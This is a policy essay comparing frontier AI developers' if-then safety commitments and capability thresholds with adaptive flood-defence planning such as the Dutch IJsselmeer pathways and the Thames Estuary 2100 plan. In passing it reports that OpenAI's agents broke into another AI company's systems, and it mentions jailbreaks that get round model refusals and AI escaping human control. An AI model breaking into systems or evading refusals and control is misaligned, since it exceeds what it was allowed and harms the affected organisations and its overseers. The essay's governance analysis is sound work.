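# If-Then Commitments in Frontier AI Safety, Read as Adaptive Plans

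## What if-then commitments and adaptive plans are

An if-then commitment is a promise about an AI model that its developer may not have built yet. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that must be in place if one of its models ever has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing such promises in 2023. The documents have various titles, and "frontier safety framework" is a convenient name for all of them.

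In an adaptive plan, planners commit to some actions now and prepare others to take if the conditions they monitor change. Flood and defence planners wrote such plans long before anyone did so for AI. A coastal authority may strengthen a dike this year, reserve land for a storm barrier, and start building the barrier only when the sea has risen by a stated amount. In both these plans and if-then commitments for AI, people decide beforehand what to do if a measurement crosses a threshold, without having to know when that will happen.

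### Karnofsky's formula and his example

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, states the idea most plainly: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Karnofsky adds that the developer will, if needed, delay deployment, development or both so that these mitigations, or safeguards, are ready in time. Companies can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and regulators could in principle enforce one.

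The term "if-then commitments" comes from "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors published in *Science* in 2024. Karnofsky helped shape the idea in 2023, when he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define policies of this kind and argue for them in public. He states that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he discusses, and that through his spouse he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. This does not affect the definition, but it is a reason to read his account of the benefits as an advocate's.

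His worked example starts from the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical and biological weapons. A person with the right knowledge could make some of these weapons on a fairly modest budget, but few people have that knowledge. Such a model would make that knowledge available to anyone with access, including the rare person who wants to use it.

The *tripwire* is the capability that triggers the commitment (*capability threshold* is the more general term). Karnofsky sets it at the point where a model could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes the actor as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field, and says a substantial chance might be anything over 10 percent. He doesn't define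 how much damage counts as catastrophic, which someone would have to do before testing a model against the tripwire.

The commitment needs two safeguards because the advice can get out in two ways. First, a user may persuade the model to give it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, get around the refusals, and when Karnofsky wrote, nobody had a reliable way to prevent this. So a developer may deploy a model past the tripwire only in ways that reliably prevent a determined actor from extracting the advice. Second, someone may steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and undo its refusal training. The developer may therefore store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

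A developer that cannot do both must neither deploy the model nor store it. The commitment bans storage because an unreleased model is as useful to a thief as a released one. The ban also affects training, since a company that has finished training a model past the tripwire is already storing it. Karnofsky notes that in practice the commitment therefore probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

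Developers use *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do, to judge whether it has reached the tripwire. The ideal evaluation, which nobody could run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and count how many in each group made and released a weapon. Karnofsky starts from this ideal and describes tests that people can run. Volunteers might attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A human expert might play the part of the model over a chat channel, to show which steps call for the most advice. The most common tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry, are much cheaper, but they are easier than the task the tripwire describes. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be near it.

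That asymmetry soon mattered. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, the "if" that triggered the safeguards had become a failure to show that the capability was absent.

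Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is that someone who expects a dangerous capability next year and someone who never expects it can support the same commitment. If the sceptic is right, it should require little beyond running the tests. Such a commitment also gives a company a reason to work out what its security team will need and by when. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also thinks if-then commitments are better suited to a small number of discrete catastrophes, which one can try to prevent, than to harms that build up over many smaller incidents.

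### The frameworks now in use

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes what the documents have in common. Each company defines in advance the conditions under which continuing without more safeguards could be too dangerous, and commits to apply adequate safeguards or stop. The conditions are levels of capability, which serve as a proxy for risk. Companies test what a model can do and infer the danger from that. Pistillo also collects other researchers' criticisms, mainly that the thresholds are worded so loosely that two careful readers could disagree about whether a model had crossed one. The three best-known frameworks show how much the wording varies.

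Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold nearest to Karnofsky's tripwire covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives no figure for "significantly". The threshold for automating AI research is more exact. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

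Anthropic's policy also only partly fits the definition of an if-then commitment. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and more ambitious ones that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. Earlier versions were stricter. Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic still makes a promise in Karnofsky's sense for weapons of known types, where it commits to maintain or improve its existing protections. For automated research, Anthropic lists work it will do itself, but whether it meets the full industry standard depends on what its competitors do.

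The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three categories of capability and defines its thresholds by what a model can do. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes Critical, the higher of the two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches it if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI's rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, whether or not it plans to release the model.

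This "if" has already come true. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already begun to revise the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, published in August after OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company's systems. At the end of October, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 thresholds to a new model. Meanwhile, its practice has moved ahead of the document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model passes from research to internal use and another before its public release.

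Google DeepMind's document is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google defines each of its thresholds, called *critical capability levels*, as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+* that a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1 also introduced *tracked capability levels*, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. In October, Google was assessing models against both kinds of level, as its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows.

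In 2024 Karnofsky noted that Google, unlike the other two companies, had not matched particular safeguards to particular levels. Google has since partly done so by recommending a degree of security for the weights of models that cross its misuse thresholds. But it may still wait until a model crosses a threshold to choose the specific measures, and it may accept less security than it recommends if it judges the existing protection adequate.

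Beyond these three companies, if-then commitments are fairly common and mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and report that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legally required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists 12 developers with a published policy. That list predates February 2026, since it includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

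### Deep uncertainty and the vocabulary of adaptive plans

*Deep uncertainty* is the situation in which the parties to a decision do not know the probabilities of different futures, or cannot agree on them. A flood planner who knew how fast the sea would rise could schedule a higher dike before the present one became too low. With only reliable probabilities, the planner could still choose a safety margin and know the odds of its failing. Under deep uncertainty, those odds are unknown or disputed. Much of the argument about AI takes place under deep uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. A safeguard timed for one of those futures would come too early or too late in another.

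Planners who face deep uncertainty first ask under what conditions the present arrangements would stop working, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise. The most fully developed method of this kind is *dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (DAPP), which Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat published in 2013. It goes step by step from framing the problem to monitoring the finished plan.

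Suppose a town lies behind a sea dike that keeps its streets dry until the mean sea level has risen by one metre. (The town and figures are invented.) That one-metre rise is the dike's *tipping point*, the condition under which an action no longer meets the plan's objective. The sea may reach that level around 2080 if it rises quickly or after 2150 if it rises slowly, and this range of years is the dike's *sell-by date*.

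The town's *signpost*, the quantity it tracks to see whether the plan still works, is the mean sea level at a gauge in the harbour. The next measure on its list is a storm barrier, which has a *lead time* of twenty years between the start of work and the day it can hold back a flood. If the town waited for the full metre before starting work, it would spend those twenty years behind a dike that was too low. Its plan therefore sets a *trigger* at 60 centimetres, the reading at which work on the barrier must start. A reading of 50 centimetres is a *signal*, a warning that the trigger is near and that the town should secure the funding.

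Instead of choosing the barrier, the town could raise the dike or move its lowest streets uphill. The point at which it can switch from the old dike to any of these three measures is a *transfer station*. A *pathway map* shows every sequence of measures that keeps the streets dry. The rise of the sea runs along the bottom, and each measure has a line that stops at its tipping point. The map looks like a metro map, except that its lines run forward in time, so the town can't go back along them.

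Some of this vocabulary fits Karnofsky's example easily. The model's skill as a weapons adviser is a signpost, the evaluations correspond to the harbour gauge, and the two safeguards are the prepared action. His tripwire is harder to classify. It is a tipping point because it marks where ordinary protections no longer keep the risk down, but in the basic formula it is also the moment to act, which makes it a trigger. Karnofsky recognises this difficulty and suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show the tripwire is fairly near. The formula provides for one set of safeguards, with delay as the fallback, and has nothing like a transfer station or a map.

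Being able to delay may make up for much of what an if-then commitment lacks as an adaptive plan. A developer can stop training a model that is approaching the commitment's threshold, whereas a town cannot hold back the sea while it builds defenses. The developer may therefore need fewer other options. But stopping is less useful if a rival keeps going, or if the developer finds it too expensive to stop. So we need to find out which parts of an adaptive plan an if-then commitment contains and whether the missing parts matter.

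## How flood and defence planners build an adaptive plan

The adaptive plans that flood engineers write today derive partly from a method developed for the United States Army. Around 1990 the Army was planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, at first by projecting present trends into a likely future. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed an alternative, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc soon made even the near future hard to project. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes RAND's method in five steps. Planners take an organisation's existing plan and look for ways it could fail.

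### Assumptions, signposts and triggers

Planners start with the plan's assumptions, the assertions about the future that underlie what the organisation does or intends to do. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it proved false. Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" in his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. Few organisations write all of their assumptions down, so planners have to recover them from documents and interviews.

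Next, planners look for events that could plausibly break an important assumption within the planning period. In the Army exercise, experts contributed questions about the world 25 to 30 years ahead, on the reasoning that people ask about changes that worry them. One question was whether the United Nations had become cohesive and strong enough to enforce its own sanctions. If it had, the Army could no longer assume it would play a primary role in keeping the world stable.

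The other three steps prepare for such a failure. Planners define *signposts*, which are signs that an assumption is becoming more vulnerable, *shaping actions*, which are meant to prevent the failure (or bring it about, if they would welcome it), and *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation in case it happens anyway. For instance, the Army assumed that its long-range weapons would stay effective. One signpost was a demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. Planners knew roughly how long a demonstrated technology takes to reach the field, so they could also estimate when they would face it. The main shaping action was to spend enough on research to keep the weapons ahead of any countermeasures.

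Hedging takes more work, because planners must replan as though the assumption had already failed and then ask which options to preserve now. Dewar and colleagues thought the Army should start hedging at once against the failure of its long-range weapons, because the first warning might come in battle, as it had with anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

They define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption", and they found "clearly" the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict in place of the United States, that would be some evidence that it was taking over as the world's policeman, but even seven interventions in a row would not settle whether it was. The AI companies whose 2025 tests could not rule out help with biological weapons faced the same ambiguity.

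A signpost must also be genuine, because a military opponent may send false signals. Flood planners can mostly ignore this, since nobody has much reason to fake a tide gauge reading. This condition matters for AI because the developer often runs the tests itself, and a high score may delay the developer by months.

Sometimes a single event is a clear enough signal. Dewar and colleagues describe how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell considered building a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The investment depended on gas prices holding, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of the continent's oil and gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked out that the agreement might lapse if Soviet politics loosened, so they listed the politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel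 Aganbegyan. The event they were watching for came in 1985, when Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

In this early vocabulary, a signpost can be either the thing planners watch or the point at which it becomes alarming. Warren Walker and colleagues introduced *adaptive policymaking* in 2001, and others developed it further. Planners who use it call only the thing they watch a signpost, and call the point of alarm a *trigger*. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) trace adaptive policymaking directly to assumption-based planning in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. In adaptive policymaking, planners write a basic plan, strengthen it with measures they can take at once, and hold the remaining actions in reserve until a trigger event occurs.

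When a trigger event occurs, planners may defend the existing plan without altering it, correct it, or use a new opportunity. If the plan's assumptions are clearly no longer valid, they reassess the whole plan. Karnofsky's formula for if-then commitments includes only one of these responses, a correction specified in advance. It has no trigger for a developer to reconsider whether the threshold was right.

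Haasnoot and colleagues point out that adaptive policymaking does not explain how to find a plan's vulnerabilities, how to order the actions, or how to choose between hedging against a problem now and waiting for a trigger. Dutch water planners had meanwhile been working on how to order actions.

When the Netherlands received new national climate scenarios in 2006, planners had to update the strategies they had based on the old ones. A plan based on a particular forecast has to be updated each time the forecast changes. Dutch researchers therefore built their plans on tipping points, which stay the same when a new scenario comes out. Only the sell-by dates change, and those can be rough. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it sufficient to know that an action will probably last about 50 years, at least 40 and at most 60.

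Once planners knew the tipping points for several actions, they could map the routes from one action to the next, a technique called *adaptation pathways*. The map does not show what to do immediately, so DAPP combines it with the signposts, triggers and prepared responses of adaptive policymaking.

### The ten steps on the IJsselmeer

Haasnoot and colleagues demonstrated DAPP on the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake fed by a branch of the Rhine and separated from the sea by a dam, the Afsluitdijk. Together with a neighbouring lake, it is the main reservoir of the lower Rhine delta and supplies large parts of the country in dry periods. Farmers use the water for irrigation, and water managers use it to flush out salt that seeps up from below. The authors simplified the case heavily and present it as an illustration and a first, tentative test.

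In step 1, the planners describe the system, define success and name the main uncertainties. Success here meant no floods, no harm to nature, and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with a shortage about once in ten years, as now. By 2100, the sea might rise by 35 to 85 centimetres, and the population might fall from 16 million to 12 million or grow to 24 million. Summer rainfall might increase slightly or drop by 19 percent.

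In step 2, planners compare the present system with those futures, assuming no new policies. For the lake, they found that it would have to store more water or people would have to use less.

In step 3 planners list possible actions, and in step 4 they estimate what each would achieve, how long it would last and what it would cost. The ten actions for fresh water are below, with relative costs on a scale where 0 means little or no cost.

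| Action | Lasts until | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the current plan with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake in droughts | 2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake level slightly (+0.1 m) | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | + |
| Lower the lake in dry periods (−0.6 m) | 2060–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake level further (+0.6 m) | 2070–2090 | + |
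| Lower the lake further in dry periods (−0.8 m) | 2100 | ++ |
| Raise the lake level most (+1.1 m) | After 2100 | ++ |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | ++ |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | + |

Haasnoot and colleagues had no model fast enough to simulate all of this, so they combined expert judgement with earlier studies and some preliminary modelling. They knew roughly how much lake water people would need in 2050 and 2100, and they assumed climate and society would change at a steady rate. They expected the current plan to last about 30 years and thought improvements could add about ten more. These estimates are difficult to reconcile with the first row of the table if the years are counted from 2013. The dates are best read as a rough guide to which actions will stop being sufficient first.

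Step 4 also shows which choices rule out others. To protect the land around the lake from floods, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, so that excess water still drained out by gravity, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. If they chose the pumps, they would give up every option that relies on raising the lake to store water for droughts.

In step 5 the planners join the actions into pathways. When one action reaches its tipping point, they can switch to any other that still meets the objective. They leave out sequences that make no sense, such as starting with the most drastic measure, which may never become necessary and remains available later. Similarly, the Dutch would have little reason to change their crops after rebuilding their infrastructure for a much higher lake. The resulting map has a separate time axis for each of two climate scenarios,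 because the same action reaches its tipping point sooner in one than in the other.

In step 6, planners narrow the map to a few preferred pathways, and the choice depends partly on values. They might favour converting farmland to other uses because the table shows that this lasts beyond 2100 at a modest cost, but the farmers may disagree. Haasnoot and colleagues drew a route for each of three outlooks. People who trust the government to control nature would manage the lake's level, those concerned with the environment and equity would fit farming to the water available, and those who favour markets would rely on technology to save water and improve crops.

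These routes separate at three decision points: the end of the current plan, after the small rise in the lake level, and after the gains in efficiency. All three outlooks could accept more efficient water use as a first move. The plan might then move to the small rise in the lake level and later, if necessary, to a larger one or to different crops. People who disagree about where the plan should end can still agree on the first step. If-then commitments have a similar appeal, although the two sides in that case agree on a condition that one of them expects never to be met.

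In step 7 the planners choose signposts and triggers and prepare actions that keep the pathways open. For the IJsselmeer, DAPP's founding example, the signposts cover the natural system, people's use of water, and public attitudes, such as how much risk of drought people will accept. The DAPP paper suggests tracking farmland and the crops grown on it, which change slowly and are easy to observe. It gives sell-by dates for a dozen actions but no numerical value at which anyone must act.

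Step 8 is the plan itself, which separates what the government should do now from what can wait. The government could begin with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. It would not need to raise the lake substantially before about 2080, but careless building along the shore before then could make that impossible, so it would restrict what people may build there. It would also invest in research on hardier crops. When old sluices and dams needed maintenance, it could replace them with structures that work with a higher or lower lake. A dry year might make the public readier to accept expensive measures. In steps 9 and 10 the government carries out the first actions and monitors the signposts.

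Haasnoot and colleagues report that newer model results had changed the dates. With the pathways as drawn, a shortage might occur only once in 100 years. Their target allowed one every ten years, and by that standard the current plan might last about 50 years instead of 30. The estimate rose by two decades mainly because the first analysis had in effect used a stricter standard than the one in the plan. Planners should decide how much failure is acceptable before estimating how long a measure will last.

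### The Thames plan in use

The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 and has reviewed it several times since. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), it was the first British flood-risk strategy built around adapting to climate change. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river near Woolwich in London, closes against high tides and storm surges, and walls and embankments line the rest of the estuary.

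The plan requires owners of the defences downstream of the barrier to raise or otherwise adapt them, and owners upstream to do the same later. For the end of the century, the agency has kept several options open, including upgrading the barrier and building a new one further east. The agency gives the owners target years and changes them when conditions change.

The Environment Agency monitors a set of indicators for the Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, wildlife habitat and the number of people and homes in the floodplain. After a review, the agency can switch to another pathway, revise its recommendations or change the deadlines. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's ten-year monitoring review, gives faster sea level rise as a reason to bring a deadline forward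 and slower rise as a reason to put it back.

At the five-year review, there was little reason to change the plan because of sea level. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) put the rise between 1999 and 2014 at about 4.5 millimetres a year, slightly above the plan's projection, and judged a much faster rise unlikely. By 2021 the agency's higher scenario included a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100. But measured sea levels were still rising at about the rate the original plan expected, so the agency saw no need to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier.

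The plan changed because the barrier was closing more often, and the agency needs time between closures to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would let the agency rely on the barrier less, so the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) lists a deadline of 2050 for the upstream defences, instead of the original 2065. Brand and Haigh describe the modelling tool behind the change. It combined newer climate data with the natural cycle of the tides, which makes closures more frequent in some years than in others. If the agency had monitored only sea level, it might not have changed the date.

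The update also moved the deadline for choosing what will succeed the present barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Every option remains open until then. When it announced the update, the agency said the plan remained on the right pathway and attributed the earlier milestones to accelerating sea level rise. The reviews give a fuller explanation, in which the frequency of barrier closures also mattered.

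On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency published a summary of a 15-year monitoring review on the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build, so a decision in 2040 could be too late.

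This is a newspaper's account of what officials said, and the agency has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing options to upgrade or replace the barrier. If the officials are right, the date for the plan's most expensive measure was wrong by ten to twenty years, and a full review had confirmed that date only three years earlier. Planners who review a plan regularly may still notice a mistake too late to fix it.

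Setting a new deadline also does not fund the work. When the update came out, the IET, a professional body for engineers, reported a gap in the funding for the plan, which was estimated to cost £16 billion in total.

### Whether adaptive plans work

There is little direct evidence that adaptive plans produce better results than ordinary ones. Dewar and colleagues explained in 1993 that short-term success doesn't prove that a long-term planning method works, and that following one plan for decades doesn't either, unless a competing plan runs alongside it. London, for example, cannot run two flood strategies on the same river. Dewar and colleagues proposed a more modest test, whether planners find the method useful, and judged their own method a success by it. The Army had used the method to plan doctrine and personnel, but its use elsewhere was still too recent to judge.

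Haasnoot and colleagues accept this difficulty and try the method on a simplified case, so that they don't have to wait a century. They also say there is evidence that adaptive policies are effective and worth their cost. For effectiveness they cite a study by Kwakkel, one of the designers of DAPP, and colleagues. The cost-benefit study they cite was still awaiting publication. Practitioners' interest in the method shows demand for it but is little evidence of its effects. The Dutch Delta Programme, the government's long-term programme for flood safety and fresh water, included the IJsselmeer case in its guide to adaptive planning, and policymakers particularly liked the map, the signposts and the triggers.

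The Thames reviews are better evidence, but of a narrower claim, that an agency can keep monitoring a plan for more than a decade and change important dates because of what it finds. They do not show that London is safer than it would have been under a fixed schedule that competent engineers revised whenever they saw a problem. For someone writing an if-then commitment, DAPP is therefore more a source of good questions than a proven standard. A critic who faults a developer for skipping one of DAPP's ten steps has to explain what would go wrong as a result.

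Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge the method's weaknesses. It is more complex than comparing a few strategies at one or two future dates, and a real case can have a huge number of possible pathways. A pathway map works best with a single main objective, but most real plans have several. Planners need quantitative targets to judge whether an action has failed, but policymakers sometimes keep them vague on purpose. Some signposts are too noisy to be much use. River flood peaks vary so much from year to year that a lasting change could go undetected for a long time, whereas sea level and land use change gradually.

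They also say an advantage of the method is that it shows how long politicians can postpone a decision when conditions are unfavourable. This can help if the estimate is right, but it also gives politicians who would rather not act a respectable reason to wait. The sell-by date of the IJsselmeer's current plan moved by 20 years within one paper, and the Thames Barrier's may have moved by as much in the other direction. Estimates this uncertain should be used with care when justifying a delay.

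### The ten steps beside an if-then commitment

The table compares Karnofsky's formula, with the tests that support it, to the ten steps of DAPP.

| DAPP step | Counterpart in an if-then commitment |
|---|---|
| 1. Define success and the uncertainties | Partial: the aim is to prevent catastrophe, often without a figure |
| 2. Find where the present system would fail | Yes: an account of how a model could cause the harm |
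| 3. List possible actions | Partial: one set of safeguards, with delay as the fallback |
| 4. Estimate how long each action will last | None |
| 5. Assemble pathways | None |
| 6. Choose preferred pathways | None |
| 7. Set signposts, triggers and prepared actions | Yes: evaluations, a capability threshold and safeguards |
| 8. Write the plan, including what to do now | Partial: mostly what to do later |
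| 9. Carry out the first actions | Partial: begin testing and prepare the safeguards |
| 10. Monitor | Yes: repeat the evaluations |

The formula is strongest at step 7, which is the weakest part of the IJsselmeer case. Haasnoot and colleagues could estimate how long a higher lake would be enough but did not say which reading should start the work. An AI developer that follows the formula names the capability that requires stronger security but doesn't estimate how long that security will be enough or say what should come after it. The frameworks in use fill in some of these rows. Anthropic, for example, lists safeguards for more than one capability threshold. But a list of thresholds doesn't show which early choices would close off later ones, as a pathway would.

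In some ways, if-then commitments resemble assumption-based planning more closely than they resemble DAPP. A developer that releases a model with ordinary protections is assuming that the model cannot guide an amateur through making a weapon. That assumption is load-bearing, and it could fail as models improve. The evaluations are its signposts. Tightening security before test results require it would be a hedging action, since it prepares the developer for the assumption to fail. A shaping action would try to keep the assumption true, perhaps by removing dangerous material from the training data. Karnofsky's formula does not cover shaping actions, because it starts from a model that already has the capability.

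It is an open question whether these resemblances reflect any direct influence. The flood planners' approach has a documented origin in assumption-based planning, but the best-known precedent for the AI commitments is the set of biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic loosely modelled the AI safety levels in its first policy, published in 2023, on them. The similar structure is weak evidence of influence, because people who face deep uncertainty could arrive independently at the idea of waiting for a measured condition.

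The biosafety model may still help explain why certain rows of the table are empty. A laboratory chooses its level of containment according to the pathogen it plans to handle. If it lacks the right facilities, it can decline the work, and the pathogen will usually be no more dangerous by the time the facilities are ready. Such a scheme needs clear levels and matching precautions, but it has much less need for sell-by dates or a map, because its users do not have to prepare for a hazard that grows while they build.

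## Choosing a date or a capability to set off a safeguard

The hazard grows while an AI developer prepares for it, so whoever drafts the developer's commitment has to decide what will trigger the next safeguard. The trigger could be a date, such as requiring stronger security by 1 January 2028 regardless of what models can do by then, or a capability, as in Karnofsky's formula. Most leading developers chose capabilities between September 2023 and May 2024, soon after the best-known date-based proposal failed.

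### From a six-month pause to capability thresholds

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to work on shared safety rules. If developers refused, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The pause was meant to start immediately, without anyone first having to show that a model could do anything dangerous, but no leading developer paused.

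Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models required safety measures that were not yet in place. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general form of such a policy a few days later and disclosed that it had helped Anthropic write its policy.

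Before hosting a summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November, the British government asked leading developers about their policies for "responsible capability scaling". DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI were among the companies that published responses. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write similar frameworks.

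As Karnofsky notes, the companies that made the Seoul promise meant to have their frameworks ready by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They set a date for writing the frameworks, but relied mainly on capability thresholds within them. This makes sense because a company knows roughly how long a policy takes to write, and anyone can check whether it has published one.

Even some campaigners who feared human extinction called for a conditional pause. In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which member countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (Otto, 2024) presents the treaty as an alternative to the immediate global pause that the activist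 group PauseAI wants. Many people find an immediate pause politically unacceptable while human-level AI may still be far away.

The proposal leaves government AI safety institutes to decide how close is too close. One commenter complained that this put off the crucial detail, and Otto agreed that others would have to fill it in. The proposal is more exact about exemptions. A developer could keep training general-purpose models if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which Otto gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. But the Federation of American Scientists had pointed out that there was no standard scientific method for measuring catastrophic risk from AI, so it's unclear how anyone could meet that condition.

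### The argument of October 2023

The first responsible scaling policies (RSPs) divided people who worried about the same risks. On 14 October 2023, evhub (2023), a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, posted *RSPs are pauses done right*. Evhub welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained that it lacked a coherent policy position. Good RSPs were a concrete proposal and, in evhub's view, a necessary first step. The title makes sense because a six-month pause ends on schedule even if no one has made the next model safer, while a developer that pauses because a safeguard is missing can resume when the safeguard works.

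Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, made a more modest case for it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that even a preliminary policy such as Anthropic's created urgency about protective measures, and made a pause more likely if those measures could not be ready in time. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation.

Critics answered that the policies were risk management done wrong. Risk managers normally begin by stating how much risk is acceptable, and the Federation of American Scientists later noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly done so. The critics also objected that tests for known dangers cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. They argued that a developer that cannot estimate a risk should pause until it can. Some also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it implies that the developer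 will keep scaling.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) sympathized with both sides. If it had been up to him, the world would have paused at once, but he was less sure about a partial pause. He thought a partial pause would do harm if it relied on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, was enforced unevenly, and did not slow progress in hardware and algorithms. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who did not share his fears.

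The critics were right that the early policies did not state an acceptable level of risk, and the IJsselmeer estimates showed how much can depend on that level. But this is not a reason to prefer dates to capabilities, because the signatories of the March letter did not state an acceptable level either, and they did not derive their six-month figure from one.

### The case for waiting for a capability

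People who disagree about timelines can still agree on a capability trigger, which is why the newsletter Transformer calls the approach worldview-agnostic. In 2024 this appealed to people who wanted AI policy to rest on evidence, including some who doubted that AI would ever be catastrophically dangerous. If a date set off the safeguard instead, the doubters would have to accept it even if they turned out to be right.

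Testing is a smaller burden than a six-month halt, but the more realistic trials take months and a lot of money. Less expensive tests can be inconclusive, as several companies found in 2025. A sceptic who accepted a capability trigger because it required little beyond testing might feel misled if safeguards followed an inconclusive result.

Another argument concerns when a pause does the most good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a global pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of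 opportunities to learn and hardly reduced the risk of catastrophe. A pause at the point implied by the first scaling policies would have come when researchers could learn more from the models and there was more risk to reduce.

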